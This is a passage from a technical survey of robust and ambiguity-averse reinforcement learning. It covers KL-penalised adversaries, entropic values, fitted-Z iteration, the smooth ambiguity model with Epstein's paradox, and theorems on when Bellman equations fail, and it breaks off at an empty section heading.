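The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and a penalty that does not depend on the agent's policy. The adversary must also be free to change the probabilities at each state and action separately, which is the rectangularity assumption again. In the delivery robot's case, the adversary can slow both the bridge and the tunnel, and it incurs no extra penalty for a combination that no data support.

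Earlier links between risk and robustness were weaker. The most common earlier formulation, the Markov risk measure, counts the agent's own randomisation as risk, and the corresponding adversary's options depend on the policy. Zhang and colleagues count only the randomness of the environment. The two approaches agree for deterministic policies.

The penalised value also differs from the entropic value of the whole discounted return. Discounting a random amount by γ before taking its entropic value is equivalent to taking its entropic value with aversion θγ and then discounting the result. In the entropic value of the whole return, the aversion to risks t steps ahead is therefore θγ^t. With γ = 0.9, it falls to about a third of θ after ten steps. The Bellman equation above instead uses θ at every step. The two objectives agree if there is no discounting and the number of steps is fixed.

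### Training by policy gradient

A policy-gradient method improves a policy by adjusting its action probabilities in the direction that raises the policy's value fastest. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient has the same form as in an ordinary MDP, except that it averages over trajectories drawn from the adversary's transition probabilities. In a problem small enough for the agent to store a separate probability for each action in each state, following the exact gradient leads to the best policy. This isn't always true for Markov risk measures.

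The theorem requires the probability of visiting each state under the adversary's model to stay above some positive minimum. Its bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of one over that minimum, compared with the second power for an ordinary MDP, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the difference is real or comes from their proof. The gradient requires samples from the adversary's model, but the agent only has samples from the reference model, so Zhang and colleagues use a different method to learn from data.

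### Robust fitted-Z iteration

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The Bellman equation contains the logarithm of an average, which is hard to estimate because the logarithm of a sample average is biased. The algorithm avoids this by learning the average itself:

Z(s, a) = mean over next states s′ of exp(−θ V(s′))

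The value of taking an action is then r(s, a) − (γ/θ) log Z(s, a). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set Z to 1 for every state and action.
2. For each recorded transition, use the current Z to compute the value of every action in the next state s′. Take the highest of these as V(s′) and record exp(−θ V(s′)) as a target.
3. Fit a new function Z to the targets by least squares, for example with a neural network.
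4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest r − (γ/θ) log Z.

The guarantee for this algorithm depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the agent could reach under the adversary's models. It also requires the fitted functions to represent each update closely and to stay within a known positive range. To come within ε of the best value, the algorithm then needs a number of transitions proportional to

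C² × (exp(θ/(1 − γ))/θ)² × log(number of candidate functions) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

Here C measures how poor the coverage is, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the factor involving θ is smallest at θ = 0.1. It is about 120 times larger at θ = 0.5 and about 660,000 times larger at θ = 1.

The factor also goes to infinity as θ approaches 0, so Zhang and colleagues advise against very small values of θ. This growth is probably an artefact of the bound, because at θ = 0 the problem is ordinary offline learning, which needs only a finite amount of data.

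The exponential growth at large θ is more likely to be real. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) study agents that maximise the entropic value of total reward over fixed-length episodes. They prove that if an algorithm's regret (the total value lost while learning) grows only with the square root of time, that regret must still grow exponentially with the aversion and the episode length. The one-in-a-million example suggests why, since the outcome that sets the action's value at −309 would typically be missing from a dataset of 100,000 transitions.

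Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on a ring of 14 states, where each move could miss its target by one state in either direction. With a 1% chance of a miss on each side, an agent with θ = 0.1 went for the highest reward, in a risky part of the ring, while an agent with θ = 1 chose a medium-risk part. They then tested the policies against the worst model within various distances of the reference model. The cautious policies beat the ordinary one at large distances, but more cautious policies tended to do worse at small distances. On a ring of 100 states, the fitted-Z algorithm learned good policies, but training became unstable as θ increased.

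### Later algorithms

Two later papers reduce some of the drawbacks of robust learning. The first, *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (Tang, Liu and Xu, 2024), builds every transition distribution from a small number of shared components. The adversary has to change a component everywhere it appears, which excludes many unrealistic combinations of changes. Because the penalised problem has an exact solution, the algorithm runs about as fast as a non-robust one and faster than algorithms that use hard limits. Its proofs also avoid an assumption that earlier proofs for hard KL limits needed and that is difficult to check in practice. The error bound still contains the exponential factor. In a simulated test, the non-robust algorithm did better than the robust one when the environment changed little and worse when it changed a lot.

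In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) study an agent that collects its own data in a training environment and is then deployed in a different one. A state that is rare in training may be common under the adversary's transition probabilities, so the agent may have little experience of the states that matter most. They measure this mismatch by the largest ratio of a state's probability under the adversary's model to its probability in training. Their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of this ratio, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid that dependence.

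With a hard KL limit, He and colleagues have to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The penalised version doesn't need this assumption and takes less computation, but its bound has an exponential factor that the bound for hard limits lacks. In a small simulated problem, the two kinds of agent performed similarly, and both beat an ordinary agent when the environment changed substantially.

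The adversary's behaviour changes gradually with the size of a KL penalty, but abruptly with the size of a total variation penalty. Total variation, which He et al. and Tang et al. also analyse, measures how much probability the adversary moves from some outcomes to others. In the two-outcome example, moving probability from the good state to the bad one lowers the agent's expected return by 60 per unit. If the penalty per unit is above 60, the adversary moves nothing and the action is worth 4. If it is 40, the adversary moves all of the good state's probability to the bad one and the action is worth −14.

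### Penalties on the agent's own policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a KL penalty for a different purpose, to discourage the model from changing its own behaviour. They reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the model's policy (its probabilities of producing each output) and a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty applies to the agent, and no adversary is involved.

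An adversary penalised by KL divergence solves the same problem as a KL-penalised policy, but with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose a reference policy produces an output worth +10 with probability 0.9 and one worth −50 with probability 0.1. With a penalty of KL/0.02, the best policy lowers the bad output's probability to about 0.03, and the objective rises from 4 to 6.4. An adversary with the same penalty raises that probability to 0.27, and the objective falls to −0.43. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) includes both penalties in one objective, with opposite signs and separate coefficients.

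A penalty on the policy can still provide some robustness, but only to errors in the rewards. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that planning for the worst rewards in a set is equivalent to ordinary planning with a penalty that depends on the policy. Suppose an adversary can change the rewards of two actions, as long as the squares of the changes add up to at most 1. An agent that always takes the same action can lose up to 1, but one that picks each action half the time can lose only about 0.71, because the adversary has to spread its changes over both actions. This is one explanation for why algorithms that encourage random behaviour often cope well with disturbances. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies this explanation to soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that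 rewards the agent for keeping its actions unpredictable.

A penalty that protects against errors in the transition probabilities has to depend on the value function as well as the policy, because the harm from an unexpected transition depends on how much worse the new state is. Keeping a language model near its reference policy therefore doesn't make it robust to a wrong model of how its environment responds.

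### Known randomness and ignorance

The main conceptual problem with the KL penalty is that, around a single reference model, it penalises known randomness as much as ignorance. When the odds in the running example are known, averaging and worst-case agents both act, but a penalised agent with θ = 0.02 does not, and no amount of further data would change its decision. It would also be indifferent between Ellsberg's two urns if its reference model gave a 50% chance for each.

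*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual distinction, in which robust methods deal with uncertainty about the model and risk-averse methods deal with the randomness within it. With a KL penalty around one model, the two are the same calculation, by the equivalence theorem. For small θ, the entropic value is approximately the mean minus θ/2 times the variance of the next state's value under the reference model. This variance does not measure how much data the designer had.

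The opposite error, too little caution when data are scarce, is just as serious. Suppose an agent has tried an action once and reached the state worth +10. If the designer estimates the reference model from observed frequencies, that state gets probability 1. The adversary then can't change anything, so the penalty produces no caution and the agent values the action at exactly 10. The algorithm of Tang and colleagues deals with scarce data separately, by subtracting a larger amount for states and actions with poor coverage.

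The objection is weaker when the concern is that the environment will change after training. A simulator's designer may know its transition probabilities exactly and still expect the real environment to differ. Even then, the penalty protects only against changes in the probabilities of outcomes that the simulator already produces, so it has no effect in a deterministic simulator.

The equivalence theorem allows θ to vary, so one possible repair is to use a larger value for states and actions with little data. Another is to return to several models and penalise changes in their weights, so that the agent averages over the known randomness within each model before applying any caution.

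## Smooth ambiguity as a training objective

The smooth ambiguity rule averages over the known randomness within each model before it applies any caution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed it to describe people who choose as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. Such a person values an option at

Σ over models m of w(m) × φ( expected utility of the option under m )

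The person computes the option's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values using the weights w. If φ is concave, so that its slope falls as its argument rises, a shortfall under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another.

The utility function describes the person's attitude to known randomness. For example, someone with a concave utility function turns down a fair coin toss for money. The weights describe the person's beliefs about which model is right, and φ describes their attitude to that uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, the rewards usually serve as utilities, so the argument of φ is the policy's return under the model.

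In a working version of the paper, *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (2002), Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three assumptions. People maximise expected utility when they know the odds. They also do so when they bet on which model is right, though perhaps with a different utility function. And they treat any ordinary option as a bet on the models that pays, under each model, the sure amount they would accept in exchange for the option if that model were true. The function φ converts the utilities for known odds into the utilities for bets on models. If φ is concave, the person is more risk-averse about which model is true than about a lottery with known odds. The assumption about bets on models later proved controversial.

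Increasing risk aversion does not substitute for adding ambiguity aversion, and can even have the opposite effect. In one of their examples, an investor splits a dollar between two assets. The risky one pays $3 or $1 with equal probability. The ambiguous one pays $2 or $1, and its chance of paying $2 is either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal weight on each. A moderately risk-averse investor who is neutral to ambiguity puts 48 cents in the risky asset. Making this investor ten times as risk-averse lowers that amount to 34 cents, because shifting money to the ambiguous asset reduces the risk. Making the investor strongly ambiguity-averse instead, with the same risk aversion as before, raises it to 64 cents.

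With a linear φ, the rule averages expected utilities across models. As the curvature of φ grows without limit, its ranking of options approaches that of the worst-case rule over all models with positive weight. Between these extremes, the rule uses every model's expected utility. Suppose one option has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 under four equally weighted models, and another has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Both have the same best, worst and mean values, so α-maxmin ranks them equally for every α. With any strictly concave φ, the first option ranks higher because its expected utilities vary less between models.

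### The exponential case

Most learning algorithms based on this idea use φ(x) = −exp(−θx). Converting the average back into units of return, by applying the inverse of φ, gives

value = −(1/θ) × log Σ w(m) × exp(−θ × return under m)

This is the entropic value again, applied to a policy's returns under different models instead of the values of next states. By the identity behind the KL penalty, it equals a penalised worst case over the weights:

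minimum over alternative weights ν of [ mean return under ν + (1/θ) × KL divergence of ν from w ]

The adversary can make a bad model more likely, but can't change any probability inside a model.

In the running example, acting returns +10 with weight 0.9 and −50 with weight 0.1. Its value is about +2.1 at θ = 0.01 and −0.43 at θ = 0.02, and the agent stops acting near θ = 0.0185. These figures match the earlier ones for a single transition because the arithmetic is identical. But if there is only one model and the odds are known, acting is worth +4 to a smooth-ambiguity agent at every θ, while a KL penalty on transitions still lowers the value of acting as much as before.

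For small θ, the value is approximately

mean return − (θ/2) × variance of the return across models

The variance here is 0.9 × 0.1 × 60² = 324, so the approximation gives 2.38 at θ = 0.01, which is fairly close. At θ = 0.02 it gives +0.76, so an agent that relied on it would act when the exact rule would have it decline. The variance does not distinguish deviations above the mean from deviations below it. If acting instead returned −2 with weight 0.9 and +58 with weight 0.1, the mean and variance would be unchanged, but the exact value at θ = 0.02 would be +1.62 instead of −0.43.

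The weights matter less when θ is large. Reducing the −50 model's weight from 0.1 to one in a million raises the θ at which the agent stops acting only fifteenfold, to about 0.275.

Klibanoff and colleagues show that linear and exponential functions are the only choices of φ for which adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes a decision. With a logarithmic φ, an agent in the running example would decline to act if it already had a return of 60, but would act if it had 1,000. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) reports that in experiments by Baillon and Placido, roughly 40% of subjects had a constant aversion to ambiguity and another 40% became more tolerant of it as they became better off, as the logarithmic agent does.

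For an artificial agent, constant ambiguity aversion is mostly a convenience. A designer can add a constant to all the returns without changing the best policy, and the returns can be negative, where a logarithm would be undefined. However, as with the KL penalty, the effect of θ depends on the scale of the rewards.

### Epistemic risk

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same objective by way of risk-sensitive control. They call uncertainty about the model epistemic and the environment's own randomness aleatory. Their agent holds a Bayesian belief over MDPs and maximises

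(1/β) × log of the mean over models of exp(β × return under the model)

Negative β makes the agent cautious. Setting β = −θ turns the formula into smooth ambiguity with exponential φ. (One of their more general formulas takes the expectation over all models inside the utility function, which would remove the caution altogether. It looks like a misprint, because the objective they go on to optimise by policy gradient treats each model's return separately.)

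They argue that epistemic risk deserves attention in applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from missing information. They also define a contrasting objective that applies the exponential to the total reward of each run, then averages over runs and models. This objective penalises both kinds of uncertainty at the same rate, although they describe it as sensitive only to the environment's randomness. If every model is deterministic, the total reward in a run equals the return under that model, so the two objectives coincide and both penalise epistemic uncertainty in full.

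### The urn test

A simplified version of Ellsberg's bet separates these objectives. Drawing a red ball pays 100 and a black one pays nothing. Half the balls in the known urn are red. The unknown urn is either all red or all black, with equal weight on each possibility.

| Rule | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 50 | 50 |
| Smooth ambiguity, θ = 0.02 | 50 | 28.3 |
| KL penalty on outcomes, θ = 0.02 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
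| Worst case | 50 | 0 |

The known urn has one model, with an expected payoff of 50, so its smooth value is also 50. For the unknown urn, the expected payoff is 100 or 0 depending on the model, and the smooth value is −50 × log(0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−2)), or about 28.3. A bet on black is worth the same, so the agent prefers the known urn whichever colour it bets on, as Ellsberg's respondents did.

The KL penalty in the table applies to the outcomes of the averaged model, in which red has a 50% chance for either urn. An agent with that penalty would give up more than 20 to avoid a fair coin toss, but nothing to avoid unknown odds.

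Ellsberg's Urn I is less extreme than an all-or-nothing urn because it could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. If all 101 compositions have equal weight, smooth ambiguity values the bet at about 41.8. After the agent has drawn and replaced 100 balls, half of them red, the value rises to about 49.8. With a penalty on outcomes, the bet is worth 28.3 both before and after the draws.

In *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, Hashidate (2026) analyses a more general rule with one KL penalty within each model and another on the weights over models. Smooth ambiguity is the limit in which the agent has no aversion within models. If both aversion parameters equal θ, the value under each model is −(1/θ) times the log of the mean of exp(−θ × outcome). The outer exponential cancels this logarithm and leaves the mean. Averaging these means over the models gives the mean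 of exp(−θ × outcome) under the averaged distribution, so the rule reduces to a single KL penalty around that distribution. Hashidate proves that the rule reduces this way only if the two parameters are equal.

An agent with an aversion of 0.01 within models and 0.02 between them values the bet on the known urn, where all the uncertainty lies within one model, at 38.0. It values the bet on the all-or-nothing urn, where all the uncertainty lies between models, at 28.3. An observer could work out both parameters from these two valuations. Most bets mix the two kinds of uncertainty. For Ellsberg's urn with 101 equally weighted compositions, disagreement between models accounts for 34% of the variance in the payoff, so the agent's overall aversion is roughly 0.34 times the between-model parameter plus 0.66 times the within-model parameter. That share differs from bet to bet, so no single penalty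 can reproduce the agent's choices.

Over many steps, the averaged distribution in this theorem is a mixture over whole runs. If the model is fixed but unknown, this mixture differs from the distribution given by averaging the transition probabilities, as in the two-state chain. The two are equal when models are redrawn at every step, the case Hau and colleagues study.

### Epstein's paradox

Klibanoff and colleagues present φ as a trait of the person and the weights as describing the person's information, so either can change without the other. Epstein (2010) disputes this in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, using a thought experiment in which one urn determines the contents of another.

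The setup urn holds three balls. One is labeled r, and each of the other two is labeled b or g, in an unknown split. The label on a ball drawn from this urn determines what goes into the betting urn. If the label is r, the betting urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the betting urn gets one red and two blue balls, and if it is g, one red and two green.

Someone averse to ambiguity would rather bet on red than on blue, and rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". The same reasoning applies to the labels r, b and g in the setup urn. But Epstein takes the three possible contents of the betting urn as the models, and the smooth rule assumes ordinary expected utility for bets on which model is right. The rule therefore implies ambiguity aversion for the betting urn but none for the setup urn, even though the person knows less about the setup urn. The chance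 of drawing blue from the betting urn is at least 1/9 whatever the split, because there is a one-third chance of an r and then a one-third chance of blue.

Epstein then varies the information about the setup urn, which now holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In one version the person knows nothing more, and in another they learn that each of the other two labels is on at least 20 balls. A bet on blue should be worth more in the second version. By symmetry, though, the weights on the three models are one third each in both versions, so only a change in φ could explain the difference. If φ changes with the situation, nobody can measure it in an urn experiment and then use it in a model of financial markets.

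Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein chose the wrong models. They argue that each possible split in the setup urn should be a model, because the split is what the person doesn't know. They use six balls, two of them labelled r, which leaves five possible splits between b and g. With equal weights, a prize of 100 and θ = 0.02, a bet on red is then worth 33.3, a bet on blue 30.9, and a bet on the label b 27.9. The aversion now appears for both urns and is stronger for the setup urn. Learning that the urn has at least one b and one g rules out the two most extreme splits and raises the value of a bet on blue to 32.5, without changing φ.

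Epstein had anticipated this answer and objected that a theorist who can always enlarge the set of models can explain away any contrary behaviour. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the models should distinguish everything the person has information about, a principle a theorist can apply before seeing any choices.

The reply resolves the example, but a designer still has to decide what counts as a model, and that choice affects how cautious the agent is. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the unknown urn is all red or has no red balls. If the designer treats the two possibilities as separate models, the agent values the bet at 28.3. On Klibanoff and colleagues' account, the coin's odds are known, so there is only one model and the bet is worth 50.

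The same choice arises when a simulator draws a robot's mass from a known distribution at the start of each episode. One model with known randomness is reasonable if every robot in a fleet will have its own mass, but if all the robots share one unknown mass, each possible mass should be a separate model.

Epstein's other thought experiment concerns hedging. Two urns contain red and blue balls in unknown proportions, chosen by unconnected people. A person can bet on red from either urn, or toss a coin to decide which urn to bet on. Epstein finds it natural that the coin adds nothing, and under maxmin it adds nothing, but under smooth ambiguity it can raise the bet's value. Suppose each urn is independently all red or all blue, with equal weights. At θ = 0.02, either bet alone is worth 28.3. With the coin toss, the expected payoff is 100, 50, 50 or 0 in the four possible cases, which is worth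 38.0.

Klibanoff and colleagues compare the coin toss to spreading money over independent investments, and cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which ambiguity-averse people tended to value the coin toss. An agent trained on this objective may similarly do best by randomising between two policies that are equally good on their own, which an averaging agent never needs to do.

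### Where the weights come from

The smooth rule requires a precise weight for every model, even though ambiguity aversion is supposed to be a response to missing probabilities. Epstein points out that maxmin requires only the set of models, while the smooth rule also needs the weights and φ. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, by Denti and Pomatto, raises a related worry about people who hold probabilities about their own probabilities. It is hard to say what evidence would reveal such beliefs, or why the levels should stop at two.

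Their answer is to interpret the models as possible laws governing the world and the weights as a Bayesian prior over them, as Klibanoff and colleagues had already suggested. The probabilities within a model then describe how the world behaves if that model is correct, and the weights describe someone's beliefs about which model is correct. This interpretation suits reinforcement learning because a Bayesian agent already computes a posterior over models.

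Bariletto and colleagues similarly use smooth ambiguity to train prediction models in ordinary machine learning. The unknown is the distribution that generates the data, and their weights come from a Dirichlet process, a standard Bayesian prior over distributions. The designer supplies an initial guess at the distribution and a number c for how much to trust it. After n observations, the posterior centres on a mixture of the data and the guess, with the data's share equal to n/(n + c). With c = 10 and 90 observations, the data get 90% and the guess 10%. The spread around this centre shrinks as n grows, so the designer has to choose only φ, the guess and c.

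The penalised form of the rule also gives some protection against wrong weights. Since the value is a minimum over all alternative weights ν, the following holds for any true frequencies ν:

mean return under ν ≥ value − (1/θ) × KL divergence of ν from w

In the running example at θ = 0.02, suppose the −50 model is true in one case out of five instead of one in ten. The KL divergence is 0.044, so the mean return from acting is guaranteed to be at least −0.43 − 2.22 = −2.65, and it is actually −2. The agent can therefore use rough weights and still have a limit on how much an error in them could lower its return. If the true model has a weight of zero, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

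### Recovering φ and the weights from choices

Economists like the smooth rule mainly because it separates beliefs from attitude toward ambiguity, but the separation means little if different pairs of φ and weights describe the same choices. Epstein notes that choices between ordinary options don't determine the pair. If φ is linear, for instance, any two sets of weights with the same averaged distribution lead to identical choices. Klibanoff and colleagues determine the pair by also observing bets on which model is right, but few people place such bets outside a laboratory.

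Observing how people hedge is a partial solution. In *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019), a person divides lottery tickets between an event and its complement at various odds. An expected-utility maximiser puts every ticket on one side, except at the single set of odds where both sides are equally good. An ambiguity-averse person splits the tickets at a range of odds, and under the smooth rule the probabilities implied by those odds must lie within the person's range of beliefs. The true range may be wider, so the method gives only inner bounds.

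In 2022 Denti and Pomatto proved that if the models are identifiable, choices between ordinary options uniquely determine φ, the weights and the models (up to harmless rescaling of φ and events of probability zero). Models are identifiable when some observable fact would reveal the true one with certainty. For an urn, that fact could be its contents, checked after the bet. For a repeated experiment, it could be the long-run frequency of each result.

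Their method looks for events that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options pay the same when such an event doesn't happen, changing that shared payment never changes which option the person chooses. Events that concern only which model is true have this property, so the person's choices show how they distinguish between models.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Identification of smooth ambiguity* (Polemarchakis, Selden and Song, 2025) gives conditions under which an investor's demand for assets is enough to identify the preferences. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) lets both the weights and φ vary with how well off the person is, so a person who becomes less cautious might have changed either. Ozbek's method identifies the probabilities within a model from small transfers of utility between that model's outcomes, and the weights and local shape of φ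 from transfers between outcomes of different models. The method fails if φ is linear, because transfers between models then can't be distinguished from transfers within one.

A designer can read an artificial agent's θ from its code. These results matter more when the designer wants θ to match the caution of the people the agent works for and must infer it from their choices. Identifiability is also hard to satisfy with finite data. When there are finitely many possible observations, as in Ozbek's setting, it requires that no observation be possible under two models. Most models of an MDP fail this requirement because the same short run of transitions can occur under many of them. A longer run helps only if the policy produces evidence that distinguishes the models. If the agent never tries an action, models that differ only in where that action leads remain indistinguishable however long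 it runs.

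## Why intermediate rules lack a Bellman equation

A smooth-ambiguity agent can evaluate any single policy by computing its return under each model. Evaluating every policy to find the best one is impractical, because a problem with just 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic stationary policies. Ordinary planning uses the Bellman equation to avoid this search, but almost every rule between averaging over the models and assuming the worst case lacks such an equation.

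Let ρ stand for a rule that turns a policy's returns under the different models, together with the models' weights, into one number. Let V(s) be that number when the policy starts in state s. The Bellman equation for ρ would be

V(s) = ρ, across models, of [ expected value of r + γ V(s′) under the model ]

The left side applies ρ once, to returns over the whole run. The right side computes a single step under each model, applies ρ to the results, and uses V(s′) for all later steps. Dynamic programming is correct only if the two sides are equal.

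### A two-state example

Benyamine and colleagues show the disagreement in a process with no decisions. The agent earns 1 on every step it begins in a state called Start. It then stays in Start with probability X or moves to End, where it remains and earns nothing. X is fixed but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and γ is 1/2.

For a given X, the return is 1 + X/2 + X²/4 + … = 1/(1 − X/2). Its average over all values of X is 2 log 2, about 1.386. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation uses the mean chance of staying, 1/2, and gives 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1.386 = 1.347. Repeating the step gives 1.337, and further repetitions converge to 4/3, the return in the averaged model.

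The error comes from treating every visit to Start alike. Staying is evidence that X is high, so after one stay the mean of X rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the expected return from Start rises from 1.386 to 1.545. After two stays, the expected return is 1.636. Using 1.545 as the continuation value after the first stay gives the correct initial return, 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1.545 = 1.386. But V(Start) is a single number, so it can't equal the expected return at every visit. As *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes, the value function for a given model no longer represents the value of being in a state when the model is unknown.

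The designer can't detect the problem from the computation itself. If ρ never falls when returns rise, and rises by c when every return rises by c, each Bellman step still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Value iteration therefore converges to a single answer, but that answer isn't the value of the policy under ρ.

### The characterisation theorem

Redrawing the model at every step makes the evidence worthless and rescues averaging. Benyamine and colleagues prove that almost nothing else can be rescued. Their theorem concerns rules that meet three conditions:

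- The value depends only on the distribution of the policy's returns over the models.
- The value never falls when the return rises under every model.
- The rule doesn't give every distribution the same value.

When the model is unknown but fixed, only the worst-case and best-case rules have a Bellman equation that holds in every discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, independent uncertainty about the transitions at different states, and a convex model set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. When models are redrawn, the mean also has such an equation.

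| Rule | Fixed unknown model | Redrawn models |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case or best case | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging | No | Yes |
| α-maxmin with 0 < α < 1 | No | No |
| Tail mean, alone or mixed with the mean | No | No |
| Percentile | No | No |
| Entropic value across models | No | No |

Restricting the result to problems with independence and convexity strengthens it. This excludes the hardest problems, in which even the worst case can lack a Bellman equation, and the intermediate rules can still lack one.

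Benyamine and colleagues reach the same conclusion whether they require the Bellman equation for every stationary policy or only for the best achievable values. They also prove that the equation can hold only if the same rule is applied to the whole return and inside the Bellman step. In another version of the theorem, they replace the second condition with continuity, which means that a small change in the distribution of returns can't cause a jump in value. The worst case isn't continuous because it ignores the models' weights, so only the mean qualifies, and only when the models are redrawn.

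### How the proof works

The proof uses a small process in which the agent first moves to a left-hand state with probability Z and to a right-hand state otherwise. Its return is X from the left-hand state and Y from the right-hand state. X, Y and Z may all be uncertain, independently of one another. Ignoring discounting, the Bellman equation then requires ρ(Z × X + (1 − Z) × Y) = ρ(Z × ρ(X) + (1 − Z) × ρ(Y)). Different choices of X, Y and Z give three requirements on ρ.

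If Z is known and Y is zero, the requirement is that the value scale with the returns, so halving every return must halve the value. The entropic value fails this requirement. In the running example (+10 with weight 0.9, −50 with weight 0.1), acting is worth −0.43 at θ = 0.02. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the agent gets the opportunity to act. The plan "act if the opportunity comes" has returns of +5 and −25 under the two kinds of model, and its entropic value is +1.05. The Bellman step instead gives half of −0.43, or about −0.22. So the agent plans to act but declines when the opportunity arrives, although the coin flip provides no information about the models.

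This does not contradict the theorem, which Hau and colleagues rely on, that the entropic value is the only convex risk measure of its kind that an agent can compute in stages. That theorem concerns risk in the total reward of a run. An ambiguity-averse agent first averages over known randomness, which multiplies later returns by probabilities and so changes their scale. In the example, the Bellman equation fails even without discounting.

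The tail mean passes the scaling test but fails additivity, which requires the value of a sum of independent returns to equal the sum of their values. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two independent copies of the running example, and the agent plans to act in whichever copy it reaches. Averaged over the coin flip, its expected return is +10 if both copies are good (weight 0.81), −20 if one is bad (0.18) and −50 if both are bad (0.01). With q = 0.1, the tail mean of this plan is −23. The Bellman step instead averages the tail means of the separate copies, which are both −50, and gives −50 because it does not account for how rarely both copies are bad together.

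A 2024 theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz shows that any rule that meets the conditions, leaves constants unchanged and is additive for independent returns must be a weighted mixture of entropic values at different levels of θ. These levels can include negative ones, which favour uncertainty, and the two infinite extremes. Doubling every return has the same effect on a mixture as doubling every θ in it and then doubling the result. To satisfy the scaling condition, the mixture must therefore stay the same when its θs double. Any weight on θs between 1 and 2 would need an equal weight between 2 and 4, another between 4 and 8, and so on without end, but the weights must add up to 1. Only θ = 0 and the two infinities remain, which correspond to the mean, the minimum and the maximum.

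Multiplicativity eliminates mixtures of these three. If Y is zero but Z is unknown, the agent is unsure both of its chance of reaching the left-hand state and of what that state is worth. For returns that are never negative, the Bellman equation then requires ρ(Z × X) = ρ(Z) × ρ(X). Let Z and X be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A rule that puts weight 1 − λ on the mean and λ on the minimum values each of them at (1 − λ)/2. Their product has mean 1/4 and minimum 0, so the rule values it at (1 − λ)/4. Multiplicativity requires

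(1 − λ)²/4 = (1 − λ)/4

which holds only if λ is 0 or 1. For α-maxmin, with α on the worst case, the maximum of each variable is 1 and so is the maximum of the product. All three have the value 1 − α, and (1 − α)² = 1 − α holds only if α is 0 or 1.

The general case follows from the same pair of variables. With weights a on the mean, b on the minimum and c on the maximum, multiplicativity simplifies to a(1 − a) + 4bc = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero and one of the three weights must be 1. The process with Start and End then rules out the mean when the model is fixed.

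### Memory and randomisation

When Bellman equations hold for both policy values and optimal values, some stationary policy is optimal. Without them, an agent may do better by remembering what has happened or by randomizing its actions.

Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors, only one of which opens, and it gives equal weight to each door being the one that opens. It tries one door per step and gets a reward of 1 when it leaves. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

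| Policy | Return if the left door opens | Return if the right door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the left door | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Try the left door, then the right | 1 | 0.9 |
| Toss a coin once to choose the order | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Without memory, even an averaging agent gains from randomising, because otherwise it could keep trying the wrong door forever. Lobo and colleagues state the general result that there may be no optimal deterministic stationary policy for mean plus tail mean, and derive it from the case of plain averaging. With memory, an averaging agent no longer needs to randomise, since the last two policies both average 0.95. A worst-case agent still does, because randomising raises its guarantee from 0.9 to 0.95.

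The door example also illustrates the effect of convexity. Suppose the model set includes every mixture, so that at each attempt the left door opens with some unknown probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p. Then no policy can guarantee more than 0.909, and tossing a coin at every step achieves this value without memory.

An averaging agent can summarize its history in its current weights. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) gives an example with a deck that has two copies of one card and one of another. A player draws cards repeatedly, returning each one to the deck, and then guesses which card is duplicated. If the player starts with a weight of 3/4 on card 2 being the duplicate, drawing card 2 raises that weight to 6/7 and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. With enough draws, the player can win with probability arbitrarily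 close to 1. With equal starting weights, a player who remembers only the last card wins with probability at most 2/3.

Averaging regains an ordinary Bellman equation if the agent treats the state and the weights together as an enlarged state. The values 1.386, 1.545 and 1.636 for Start are values of this kind. However, the number of possible weights is infinite, and the extra memory doesn't always help in practice. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* tested existing algorithms that compute history-dependent policies, and these policies were worse than those its own method found using only the time and the current state.

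### How hard the problems are

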